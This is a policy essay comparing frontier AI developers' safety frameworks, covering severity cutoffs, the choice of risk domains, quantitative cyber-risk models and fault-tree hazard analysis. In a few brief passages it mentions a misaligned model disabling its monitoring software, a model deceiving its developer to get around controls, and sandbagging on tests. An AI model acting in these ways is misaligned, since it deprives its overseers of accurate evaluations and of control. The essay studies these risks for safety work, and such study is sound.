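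Fearnley and Habli do not call this change progress or decline. A wider meaning lets analysts see how different harms interact, and it pushes the writers of safety cases to specify which harms they mean. It can also overload the field, and they warn that the word "safety" stops being useful if everything is a safety issue. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares a broad idea of AI safety to asking America's workplace safety regulator to also prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers.

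This history only partly supports a high cutoff. It supports some limit on the kinds of harm that a safety case covers, since a team asked to prevent every bad outcome would do none of the work well, but it does not support excluding a death because only one person died. Traditional safety engineering would call a machine unsafe if it carried an unacceptable risk of giving one worker a traumatic brain injury. A minimum of 50 casualties, or of thousands, therefore narrows the traditional meaning of "safety". Extinction, which every cutoff in the table would include, is one of the newer additions to that meaning.

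The older meaning is also disputed. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues, 2025) describes growing pressure from governments and researchers who consider reducing physical harm necessary but not sufficient for AI. This dispute doesn't affect the injuries in the invented example, because a wrong dose of medicine is physical harm by anyone's definition.

### The case for a high bar

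Developers have good reasons to treat catastrophes separately. A company can withdraw a flattering model update in a few days, but it has no such remedy for an epidemic. OpenAI's criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable reflects this difference. There is at least a chance to notice and correct harms that build up slowly and visibly, though this helps less for people hurt in the meantime, whose injuries may be permanent.

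Attention and money are limited too. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Some precautions are expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring, which samples every token (the small pieces of text that a model processes) for signs of dangerous activity, adds about 20% to the computing needed. No company would run a separate system like this for each of a few hundred minor hazards. California's legislators similarly wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

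The remaining argument, which Anthropic also makes, is that other policies deal with lesser harms. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work covers many risks below the cutoff. How well this addresses the critics' objections depends on what those policies require.

Persuasion is a useful test case because OpenAI has handled it under both kinds of policy. The first version of the Preparedness Framework tracked it. The 2025 version dropped it because it did not meet the criteria for tracking, including the definition of severe harm. That version leaves persuasion to research, investigations of misuse and a ban on using OpenAI's products for political manipulation. For a tracked capability, OpenAI must test each covered model, send the results to an internal safety group and hold back any model that crosses the High threshold until its safeguards are good enough. The framework sets no level of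 persuasiveness that would delay a release in this way.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning unpersuasive. He accepts that society as a whole must respond to some of the problem, but points out that the earlier framework had imagined a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. It is hard to see why such a model would cause fewer than a few thousand casualties. OpenAI's Governance Framework has since restored persuasion in part, by including harmful manipulation among the risks that OpenAI must address by law. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

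OpenAI has expanded its protections for people in distress. In its October 2025 post with the figures on users in crisis, it said it already tested how models handle suicide and self-harm, and would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release. In August 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Teens, which notifies parents about dangerous conversations.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes how those protections performed. The institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, they received no parental alerts. Testers wrote these prompts to probe for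 failures, so the results cannot show how often real teenagers encounter such failures, only that a hazard can be covered by a policy and still lack a working safeguard.

OpenAI has continued to add to these policies. At the end of October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the company would cut the practical information it gives users under 18 about weapons and publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Depending on its contents, the report could help outsiders judge the lesser harms.

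The law shows a similar mixture. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and publish only catastrophic risks, but its reporting rules also cover less severe incidents. A developer must tell the state within 15 days if it loses control of a frontier model and even one person is killed or injured as a result. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Europe's AI Act goes further for one type of harm. Article 5, which Fearnley and Habli discuss, prohibits certain manipulative systems, and systems that exploit people's age or disability, when they are likely to cause significant harm to even one person.

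A developer could combine these approaches by applying the cutoff later. It would record hazards of any severity in a hazard log, a running list of hazards and what the company has done about each. It would then use severity and probability together to decide which hazards justify expensive safeguards. Limited attention is a good reason not to build a 20% monitoring system for every entry, but a much weaker reason to leave a hazard out of the log, since writing down "parental alert fails to arrive" takes a minute and gives somebody a reason to test it.

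## Choosing the catastrophic risk domains

Even with a severity cutoff, a developer can imagine more catastrophes than it can test for, so it picks a few risk domains (broad classes of catastrophic harm, such as cyber attack) and does most of its threat modelling within them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Their lists of domains overlap a good deal, but some companies explain their choices much more fully than others.

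### Four developers' lists

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has four domains. Three concern misuse: cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The fourth covers both models that speed up AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI tracks three domains in its Preparedness Framework and studies a second list of "Research Categories", which it does not yet treat as grounds for holding back a model. Meta's framework, one of the twelve compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had the shortest list of the four in its 2025 version.

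| Policy | Domains | Criteria for adding or dropping one | How the company finds candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | Set in each Risk Report; the first covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research | Explained in each Risk Report | No prescribed method |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber security; AI self-improvement | Five criteria, all of which a domain must meet | "Holistic" assessment using internal research and, where appropriate, outside advice |
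| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Early research suggests that serious risks are most likely there | Internal risk taxonomies, in-house expertise and outside research |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Cyber security; chemical and biological | Plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable | Threat modelling with internal and outside experts |

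The four companies did not choose their risk domains independently, so the overlap between their lists, which all include biological weapons, is weak evidence that they chose the right ones. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria, and Google DeepMind cites the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI among its influences. A risk that the first company overlooked could easily be missing from the others' lists too.

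The lists also mix types of harm, such as a biological attack, with abilities, such as self-improvement, and possible causes, such as misalignment. One event can therefore belong to several domains, as when a misaligned model uses its hacking skills to disable the software that monitors it. But if a model that helps run an electricity grid blacked out a country in winter by mistake, with no misuse or hidden aims involved, the accident would not fit easily into any of Google DeepMind's four domains.

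Some developers do include accidents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI, is for companies that publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then download and run. It includes the risk that a flaw in one widely used model spreads to many products, which then fail together. It leaves out loss of control because the group found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than keeping them private. This test differs from OpenAI's and Meta's because it is based on what a particular way of releasing a model adds to the risk, rather than how bad the risk is overall.

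### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk from it is:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** The company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm, by the definition discussed in the previous section.
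4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people, using tools such as those available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Biological weapons meet these criteria fairly well. OpenAI divides the pathway into five stages, which are forming the idea and then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent, and it has tests for each. It believes that if more people could create a new agent of the most dangerous class, millions could die, and that society has few safeguards to prevent this. Its High threshold directly applies the fourth criterion, since a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Measurability is the weakest point, because OpenAI describes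 its automated tests as proxies, and a model that answers questions about laboratory work well may still not get an amateur through that work.

Persuasion is harder to judge, and OpenAI did not go through the five criteria in turn when it dropped the category in 2025. It is easy to describe a pathway in which a government could use a model to hold millions of tailored conversations that stir up violence against a minority, and the harm would be severe if the violence spread. Propaganda existed long before 2021, but a campaign that once needed thousands of staff might now need ten, and the fourth criterion allows for differences in scale and cost.

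Persuasion is harder to judge against the other two criteria. Researchers can measure whether a message changes minds, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. But a changed answer on a questionnaire is far removed from a massacre, so such a test may not closely track the harm. Persuasion also tends to work slowly, which gives other people time to counter it, although nobody can undo the deaths if they fail. Persuasion fails at least one of the five criteria if they are read strictly, though it might pass them all on a generous reading.

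OpenAI also said it dropped persuasion because many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. That may be true, but it is not one of the criteria. It would also be an odd reason to stop testing, because society needs to know how persuasive the models are in order to respond.

The company seems to have applied the criteria more loosely to self-improvement, which it added as a separate category in the same revision. It describes the danger as a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Faster research would cause harm only indirectly, through later steps that nobody can yet describe in detail. There is still a good case for tracking it, since faster progress could leave a company too little time to make its next model safe. But if self-improvement qualifies with an indirect and unpredictable route to severe harm, it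 is not obvious why such a route should rule out persuasion.

### Opposite decisions on manipulation

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that the threshold put into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result.

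These decisions differ more than the companies' views of the facts do. Google DeepMind calls research on severe manipulation "nascent" and its own threshold exploratory. It also accepts that harm from manipulation would arrive more slowly than harm in other domains, and that social defences could work. OpenAI's fifth criterion treats slow, remediable harm as a reason to keep a domain off the list. Google DeepMind instead applied the same considerations to spending, and concluded that they count against very costly protection of the model's weights.

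An advantage of the second approach is that once a domain is on the list, somebody has to work out how to test for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about eleven pages to assessing the model against the manipulation threshold, roughly twice as many as to the main CBRN threshold. Page counts don't measure quality, but these suggest that measurability depends partly on where a company puts its researchers. A company that waits for good measures before tracking a domain may therefore wait longer than necessary.

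OpenAI's Governance Framework again includes manipulation as a category, which covers influence operations and election interference. In the framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but it is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind also made it easier to list a domain by introducing Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier with proportionate safeguards for harm that is significant but not severe. So far the tier covers CBRN weapons and misalignment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes this as one of the best parts of the update, but says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

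### The case for a short list

Much of the work in each domain needs rare skills. OpenAI had specialists write its tests for biological weapons, and its deeper investigations can include laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. Few people know both how a pathogen behaves and how to get the best performance out of a language model. A company that spread its specialists over forty domains would probably test each one only shallowly.

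A short list also makes it easier to hold a company to its commitments. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if a model reached the Critical threshold in cyber security, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. By 1 September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model met the threshold, the first to do so.

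Outsiders can compare that promise with what happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. But some training of Astra continued under stricter security, and OpenAI still described revising its framework as future work. People may disagree about whether a partial pause was enough, but the promise was specific enough to check, unlike a general promise to "manage all serious risks responsibly."

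These are good reasons to keep a short list of domains that receive the most resource-intensive treatment, but they don't help a company decide which domains to put on it.

### How the selection can go wrong

A developer that prefers measurable risks can stop tracking a severe one. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to its research list. Some of its reasons were reassuring, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. But it also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That limits what OpenAI can find out and isn't evidence that the risk is small. The company still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and tests whether they do, though it gave up its commitment to measure the capability itself for each covered model and to prepare safeguards for set thresholds.

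Measurability should still play a part, because a threshold that nobody can test is not much use. But it would do less damage as a guide to choosing safeguards than as a test for choosing risk domains. If a company cannot measure a capability, it can be more cautious about granting access, or assume that the model is more capable than the tests show. OpenAI already suggests something like this for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Its testers can use a conservative upper bound instead of the measured score.

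The choice of domains also depends on who makes it. Google DeepMind draws on internal taxonomies and expertise, along with outside research. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders reviews and approves the threat models, with outside advice where the company thinks it appropriate. A company with ten virologists and nobody who has run a power station will probably find more pathways to a pandemic than to a blackout, so the risks it judges plausible will partly reflect the expertise of its staff.

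Cost may also influence which domains a company tracks. When OpenAI tracks a domain, it commits to testing every covered model and perhaps delaying a profitable one, whereas a research category mostly commits it to further study. Companies therefore have an incentive to track domains where they expect to pass, or where filtering requests will be enough. The published frameworks do not show that any company chose its domains for this reason, and cyber security is a counterexample, since OpenAI's commitments there have caused expensive delays. In the companies' defence, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reasonably argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow. To be honest about its choice of domains, a company must publish which ones it left out and why.

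Using a model's capability as a stand-in for risk is probably the most consequential problem. Ziosi and colleagues found that many frameworks cover access and deployment less systematically than capabilities. They also point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its context, including its prompts, the tools connected to it and the other software it works with.

The way a model is released can affect risk more than its capability does, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 people try to use a model for an attack, and each has a 10% chance of success if the model helps. If the developer runs the model as a closed service, with filters that stop 95 of them, the other five carry out 0.5 successful attacks on average. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't block any of the 100, and the average rises to 10. Now suppose a weaker model gives each attacker only a 2% chance,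 but its weights are public. The average is 2, four times the figure for the stronger model behind its filters, so ranking the two models by capability would put them in the wrong order of risk.

Tse and colleagues try to address this by setting thresholds along four dimensions: the deployment environment, the source of the threat, the model's capability, and how well society could withstand the harm. They conclude that a company planning to publish a model's weights should set lower warning levels for capability, because it cannot add monitoring or withdraw the model later.

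The larger American developers do consider context, but mostly at a later stage. Google DeepMind looks at what its models have access to when it identifies risks, and considers the scale of a release when it judges whether safeguards are adequate. OpenAI reassesses a model after a major change to its release, such as letting customers fine-tune it. But Google DeepMind defines its main thresholds as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and treats a model below all its thresholds as an acceptable risk. It reviews safeguards in detail only after a model has crossed a threshold.

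This order makes sense if a model below the threshold could not cause the harm in any setting. Testers can help check this by giving the model the tools and extra computing power that a real attacker might use, as Google DeepMind tries to do. The order works less well when a modest capability becomes dangerous because a company has connected the model to something important and stopped watching it. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous. OpenAI plans to revise its framework to reflect the environments its models operate in as well as what they can do.

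### Who else might choose

Developers know their models best, but other people would bear most of the harm from a wrong choice, which is a reason for others, most obviously governments, to have a say. Governments can require a company to consider a domain it would rather leave out, as European law did with manipulation. They also have access to classified research on nuclear weapons, so they could fill the knowledge gap that led OpenAI to stop tracking nuclear risks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026, would have government define the hazard levels.

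A government's choice would also have weaknesses. Legislators revise laws more slowly than companies revise policies, and naming a domain does not create a way to test for it, as OpenAI's unfinished approach to manipulation shows. Officials may also start from the companies' lists. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the thinking behind Anthropic's policy, describes its author's past hope that governments would treat voluntary company practices as a "floor" for regulation if political support was strong. If governments do so, any gap in the companies' lists could pass into law unless someone checks for gaps separately.

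Standards bodies could take over part of the choice of domains from companies and politicians. Tse and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel that called for shared, standardised risk thresholds. A standard could also prescribe how companies must search for risks, and such a method would go out of date more slowly than a list of domains. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, however, existing AI standards mostly address systems built for narrow purposes, so standards bodies would have a lot to add.

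The people a catastrophe would hurt currently have the smallest role. OpenAI's list of outside advisers does not mention them, although Ziosi and colleagues note that the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to specify the relevant stakeholders. Hospital managers know which wards become dangerous first when the computers go down, and election officials know which rumours keep voters at home. Neither group could judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct. They would be most useful for nominating risks and describing how the harm would unfold, and specialists could then judge what a model could contribute to it.

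Some companies have begun to give outsiders a limited role. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request external reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic still chooses the risks and drafts the reports. Reviewers could question a developer's choices more easily if it published the risks it had considered and rejected, with the criterion each one failed. OpenAI, which already has five written criteria, would need to add a page or two to its framework to do this.

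## Building a threat model, and whether it is a top-down hazard analysis

Once a developer has chosen its risk domains, it writes threat models to work out how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe in each one. A threat model connects a harm to things the developer can test and control. The developer starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to its causes, so it could argue that threat modeling is already a top-down hazard analysis. If that is right, frontier companies do more of what safety engineers ask for than their critics acknowledge.

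*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modelling as one kind of risk modelling, which traces how a source of danger leads to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm is. In a threat model, somebody usually intends the harm, but frontier developers also use the term for harms that a misaligned model might cause by itself.

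### From a harm to a test

Published procedures differ in their details, but most include the same four steps:

1. Name the harm, who would cause it, and what access they would have to the model.
2. List the steps between that person and the harm.
3. Find the steps where a model would help most.
4. Turn those steps into tests, set a threshold for the results, and decide which safeguards to apply above it.

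*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an early example for cyber attacks. Its threat models, called risk models, each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses an AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The attacker's access depends on how the developer releases the model, so a real safety case would have to specify that too. For a model that people can download, the threat model also has to cover risks further into the future.

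The steps in this example are finding a flaw and exploiting it. A fuller list would also include reaching the machines that matter and avoiding detection.

Risk modelers have several ways to find the attack steps where AI help matters most. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Rodriguez and others that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. They counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack, then measured how much AI reduced the resources it needed. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate how likely each step is to succeed. Suppose an attack has two steps, with success rates of 80% and 5%, so that 4% of attempts succeed. An AI model that makes the first step certain raises the total to only 5%, while one that raises the second step to 20% brings the total to 16%.

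For the fourth step, Goemans and colleagues use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The developer sets a threshold by working out how people at different skill levels would score without AI, ideally by testing them. If the model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up, the developer concludes that this threat model is not a concern. This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. The testers must also show that they got the model's best performance, by giving it tools and fine-tuning it, and that it did not deliberately underperform.

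Goemans and colleagues describe what could go wrong at each stage. For example, testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does poorly on, so outsiders should check their choice.

Their way of limiting the work is more questionable. They propose that developers test at least the "easiest" threat models, which need the least skill, because a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. This assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models. A model might fail at a beginner's hacking exercise but still write a million convincing fraudulent emails. Even related skills can develop at different speeds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside analysis in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but its advantage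 in discovering them was less clear.

The template also has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues divide cyber attacks into conventional and novel ones, and write threat models only for the conventional ones. For novel attacks they rely on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for withdrawing the model. The two categories cover every possible attack by definition, but "novel" just means whatever the analyst has missed, so it doesn't identify any attacks to test. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a novel attack could do damage before monitoring detects it, and they describe uncertainty about completeness as "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

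The inability argument has become much harder to make for the most capable models. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, though with a smaller computing budget than later models had. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, did so in three of ten at first and in six of ten in a later evaluation. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards work, which requires a threat model that includes them.

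In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), testers measure how much effort it takes to get round an assistant's safeguards, and an "uplift model" converts the results into the expected yearly harm that the assistant adds through one pathway. The calculation assumes that novices need at least two weeks to succeed. If a better assistant cut that to three days, the model would leave out some of the most worrying attempts, so the developer would need to recheck the assumption with each release.

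### Putting numbers on the steps

Goemans and colleagues stated their threshold for acceptable risk in words because they thought nobody could reliably assess a numerical one. Other researchers have since tried to estimate risk in numbers, mostly for cyber attacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven experts considered hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. For each exercise, they estimated how likely criminals would be to develop and deploy malware successfully with an AI that could solve it. The results suggested the models of the time might raise the likelihood of success by 5–10%.

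The methodology from Murray and colleagues extends this idea to the whole path from attacker to damage. An analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each into factors, estimates the risk without AI, picks benchmarks that bear on each factor, and asks experts how a given benchmark result would change it. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total. For misuse, the calculation has four factors:

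expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, 100 criminal groups might each make ten attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm triples to $60 million. The extra attempts alone would double the harm, but a test that measures only whether AI makes attackers more skilful would miss them. Goemans and colleagues list this omission among the gaps in their own template.

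*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm. All four factors contributed, and none dominated across the nine. This is useful evidence against judging cyber risk by skill alone, but the size of the increase is much less certain. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine attacks. To produce estimates at scale, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked the results for implausible values. The simulated estimates of total risk were lower than the human ones and showed less uncertainty. If they were also too low for the other attacks, the published figures understate the risk. The team advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

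Anterola and colleagues use a similar calculation to look for a threshold that all companies could adopt. They add up the extra harm from every pathway and multiply the total by a number that represents how widely the developer releases the model. Public access counts as 1, restricted access as less, and open weights can count as more. By their central estimate, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm from a model like Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year. That implies about $67 billion in added harm a year with public access.

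These figures are illustrative because the team chose the success rates, attack volumes and access multipliers itself. The team also compares a yearly total with California's $1 billion threshold, which applies to a single incident.

The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on the dollar figures. A model reaches the threshold's lowest level when it can complete the entire simulated network attack within a fixed computing budget. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger this level, but with the method they name, a single success meets that requirement. A developer could fix this by requiring a higher minimum, such as 5%.

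Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons. Their attempt still showed which evidence was missing, and a developer can find such gaps with any sufficiently detailed threat model.

Murray and colleagues point out that small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but a model that spells out particular routes will inevitably miss some real ones. An expert who is asked only whether a government's hackers will get into a network may allow for routes that nobody has written down.

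### Fault trees and where their top events come from

Engineers have long used fault trees to break unwanted events into steps and alternatives. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the method as starting from an undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, and working backwards to its causes. The event goes at the top of the tree. Below it, an AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough. The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of failures that would produce the top event.

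Suppose a hospital lets an AI assistant help run its computer network. An analyst wants to know how likely the assistant is to contribute to a day-long shutdown within a year, and finds two pathways. In the first, criminals target the hospital (probability 0.5), get the assistant to help them despite its safeguards (0.2), and beat the hospital's defences (0.1). All three must happen, so the analyst multiplies them:

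0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

In the second pathway, an angry employee uses the assistant's access to shut down the network, with a probability of 0.02. Either pathway is enough, so if they are independent the total is:

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.03

The assistant might also disable the network by mistake during routine maintenance, with a probability of 0.05. An analyst thinking about attackers could easily leave this out, because nobody is attacking the hospital. Including it raises the total to about 0.08, so the first tree's answer was less than half the true figure, even though its arithmetic was correct.

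Omitting the branch could also mislead the hospital about what to fix. If the hospital halves the risk from angry employees, the total risk falls by only about an eighth, but the first tree shows it falling by a third.

Expert review may not catch a missing branch, because there is no number on the page for a reviewer to question. The evidence that reviewers catch wrong probabilities is encouraging, but it comes from only one person. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a cyber threat model, and the reviewer they were testing objected to all three.

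The multiplication can also go wrong if a probability doesn't take account of the steps before it. Criminals who can get round the assistant's safeguards may be better than average at beating the hospital's defences. If their chance of doing so is 0.3 rather than 0.1, the first pathway becomes three times as likely. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber model omits such correlations.

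A fault tree starts from a given top event. In aviation, that event usually comes from a functional hazard assessment. *What is Functional Hazard Assessment and How to Perform it?* (Vilaginés, 2023) describes this as a systematic, top-down examination of functions. Engineers ask what would happen if the aircraft failed to perform each of its functions or performed it wrongly. For instance, the wheel brakes might fail on landing, fail without warning the pilots, or come on during take-off. Engineers classify each of these "failure conditions" by how bad its effects would be.

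The classification determines how much more work engineers do. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, a catastrophic failure condition must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it, however unlikely that failure is. The hospital example would break a rule like this, because one angry employee's decision is enough to cause the shutdown. Even the passengers' entertainment screens get a simple check that they cannot start a fire or give anyone an electric shock. Engineers look at the minor systems before deciding that they need little attention.

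The FAA asks whether the crew would notice a problem and have time to respond. It does not ask for a probability of pilot error, because it does not consider such estimates feasible. Threat models for misuse often require an estimate of how many people will decide to attack, which is at least as hard to predict. This is a reason to trust a threat model's structure more than its total risk estimate.

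Examining the assistant's functions in the same way would probably have revealed the hospital's missing branch. One of those functions is to change network settings. An analyst who asks what happens if the assistant makes the wrong change will think of the accidental shutdown without imagining an attacker.

### The case that developers already do this

Threat modelling fits the usual meaning of "top-down". The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), an early version of the aviation guidance, defines a top-down analysis as one that assumes a particular failure condition and works out what could contribute to it. A developer that assumes a cyber attack on a power grid and asks how a model could contribute reasons the same way.

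Some threat models also use the engineers' techniques. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps using a process "akin to Fault Tree Analysis". Anterola and colleagues join the stages of an attack with an AND gate, and use an OR gate where an intruder could get in through either phishing or a software flaw.

The six-step framework in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) resembles hazard analysis even more closely. Developers first describe the whole system, including the people and supporting software, and the setting where it will operate. They then specify unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers, and justify their assumptions about that setting. Next they divide the system into subsystems, such as a model together with a classifier that monitors its answers. They assess whether each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome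 by itself, and finally whether several could together.

The last two steps account for the structure of the system. If each of n subsystems had an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 subsystems with a probability of 0.1% each, that is 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula for AI, partly because a developer that catches one failed attempt can restrict or shut down the other subsystems before they succeed. But many subsystems acting at once could overwhelm the people meant to respond, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to analyse that case separately.

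Feakins and colleagues, who are among the critics, liken a threat model to the "hazardous event" in the international standard. This gives threat models a recognised place in safety engineering, but it does not show that developers have identified the right ones. Feakins and colleagues note in the same paper that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify.

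### What a threat model can leave out

The main objection is that developers select their top events instead of deriving them. Ericson's (1999) tutorial on fault trees lists "hazard analysis" among the things people mistake them for. A fault tree includes only the failures that contribute to its top event, and the method cannot show that another tree is needed. Even a threat model that matched a fault tree in every respect would therefore be only part of a hazard analysis, which must also identify the top events. Aviation identifies them with functional hazard assessment, whereas frontier developers mostly rely on expert judgement and criteria such as OpenAI's.

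The framework from Clymer and colleagues has this weakness even though it considers the system. Developers list the unacceptable outcomes in the second step and divide up the system in the fourth, so they examine each subsystem only for ways it could cause an outcome already on the list. Clymer and colleagues modelled it on methods such as FMEA, which normally works in the other direction, from a part's failure to its effects.

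Goemans and colleagues seem to recognise the gap. Their template includes a claim that the developer has identified all the major risk domains, and they suggest supporting it with outside assessments or a hazard analysis such as STPA or FMEA. They would have little reason to suggest this if the threat models already served the same purpose.

Every method starts with a judgement about what matters. STPA begins with losses that stakeholders choose, and aviation engineers have to decide what counts as catastrophic. But these starting points are much broader than a developer's threat model. An analyst who starts from "people die" still has to find out how the system might kill them, which is mostly settled in advance if the starting point is "a novice makes a known pathogen". In aviation, a reviewer can also go through the list of functions and see whether the engineers missed one.

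Threat models also often lack a description of the system. The *Fault Tree Handbook* has the analyst examine the system in its environment and operation to find all the realistic ways the top event could occur. A misuse threat model may describe the attacker in detail but cover only the AI model on the developer's side, without its safeguards. This is sensible for an inability argument, since a developer does not need to analyse its filters if the model could not help an attacker even without them. Once the model can help, the risk depends on the filters, the monitors and the people who read the alerts, so the threat model needs to describe them too.

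Another problem is that the analysis may stop at a capability. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that divides the main claim into capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model has not crossed them. The sketch is only an illustration, but it follows the approach in developers' own frameworks. Touzet and colleagues found that published threat models usually do not cover the whole path from the source of danger to the harm. In their view, a capability score is an input to a risk model, but many developers treat it as the result.

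Stopping early can be sound if the logic of the tree allows it. When a pathway needs three conditions, a developer that can show one is false can ignore the other two. If an attack requires a skill that neither the attacker nor the model has, it doesn't matter how many people want to carry it out. But this closes only one pathway. To rule out the top event, the developer has to close every pathway, including those that don't need the skill. For example, a poor score on a hacking test would not rule out the hospital assistant's accidental shutdown.

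### When a threat model counts as hazard analysis

Whether threat modelling is top-down hazard analysis therefore depends on how the developer does it. It should meet four conditions:

1. The analyst describes the system, including its safeguards, the people who run it and who has access to it.
2. The pathway continues all the way to the harm, even if the developer tests only some of the steps.
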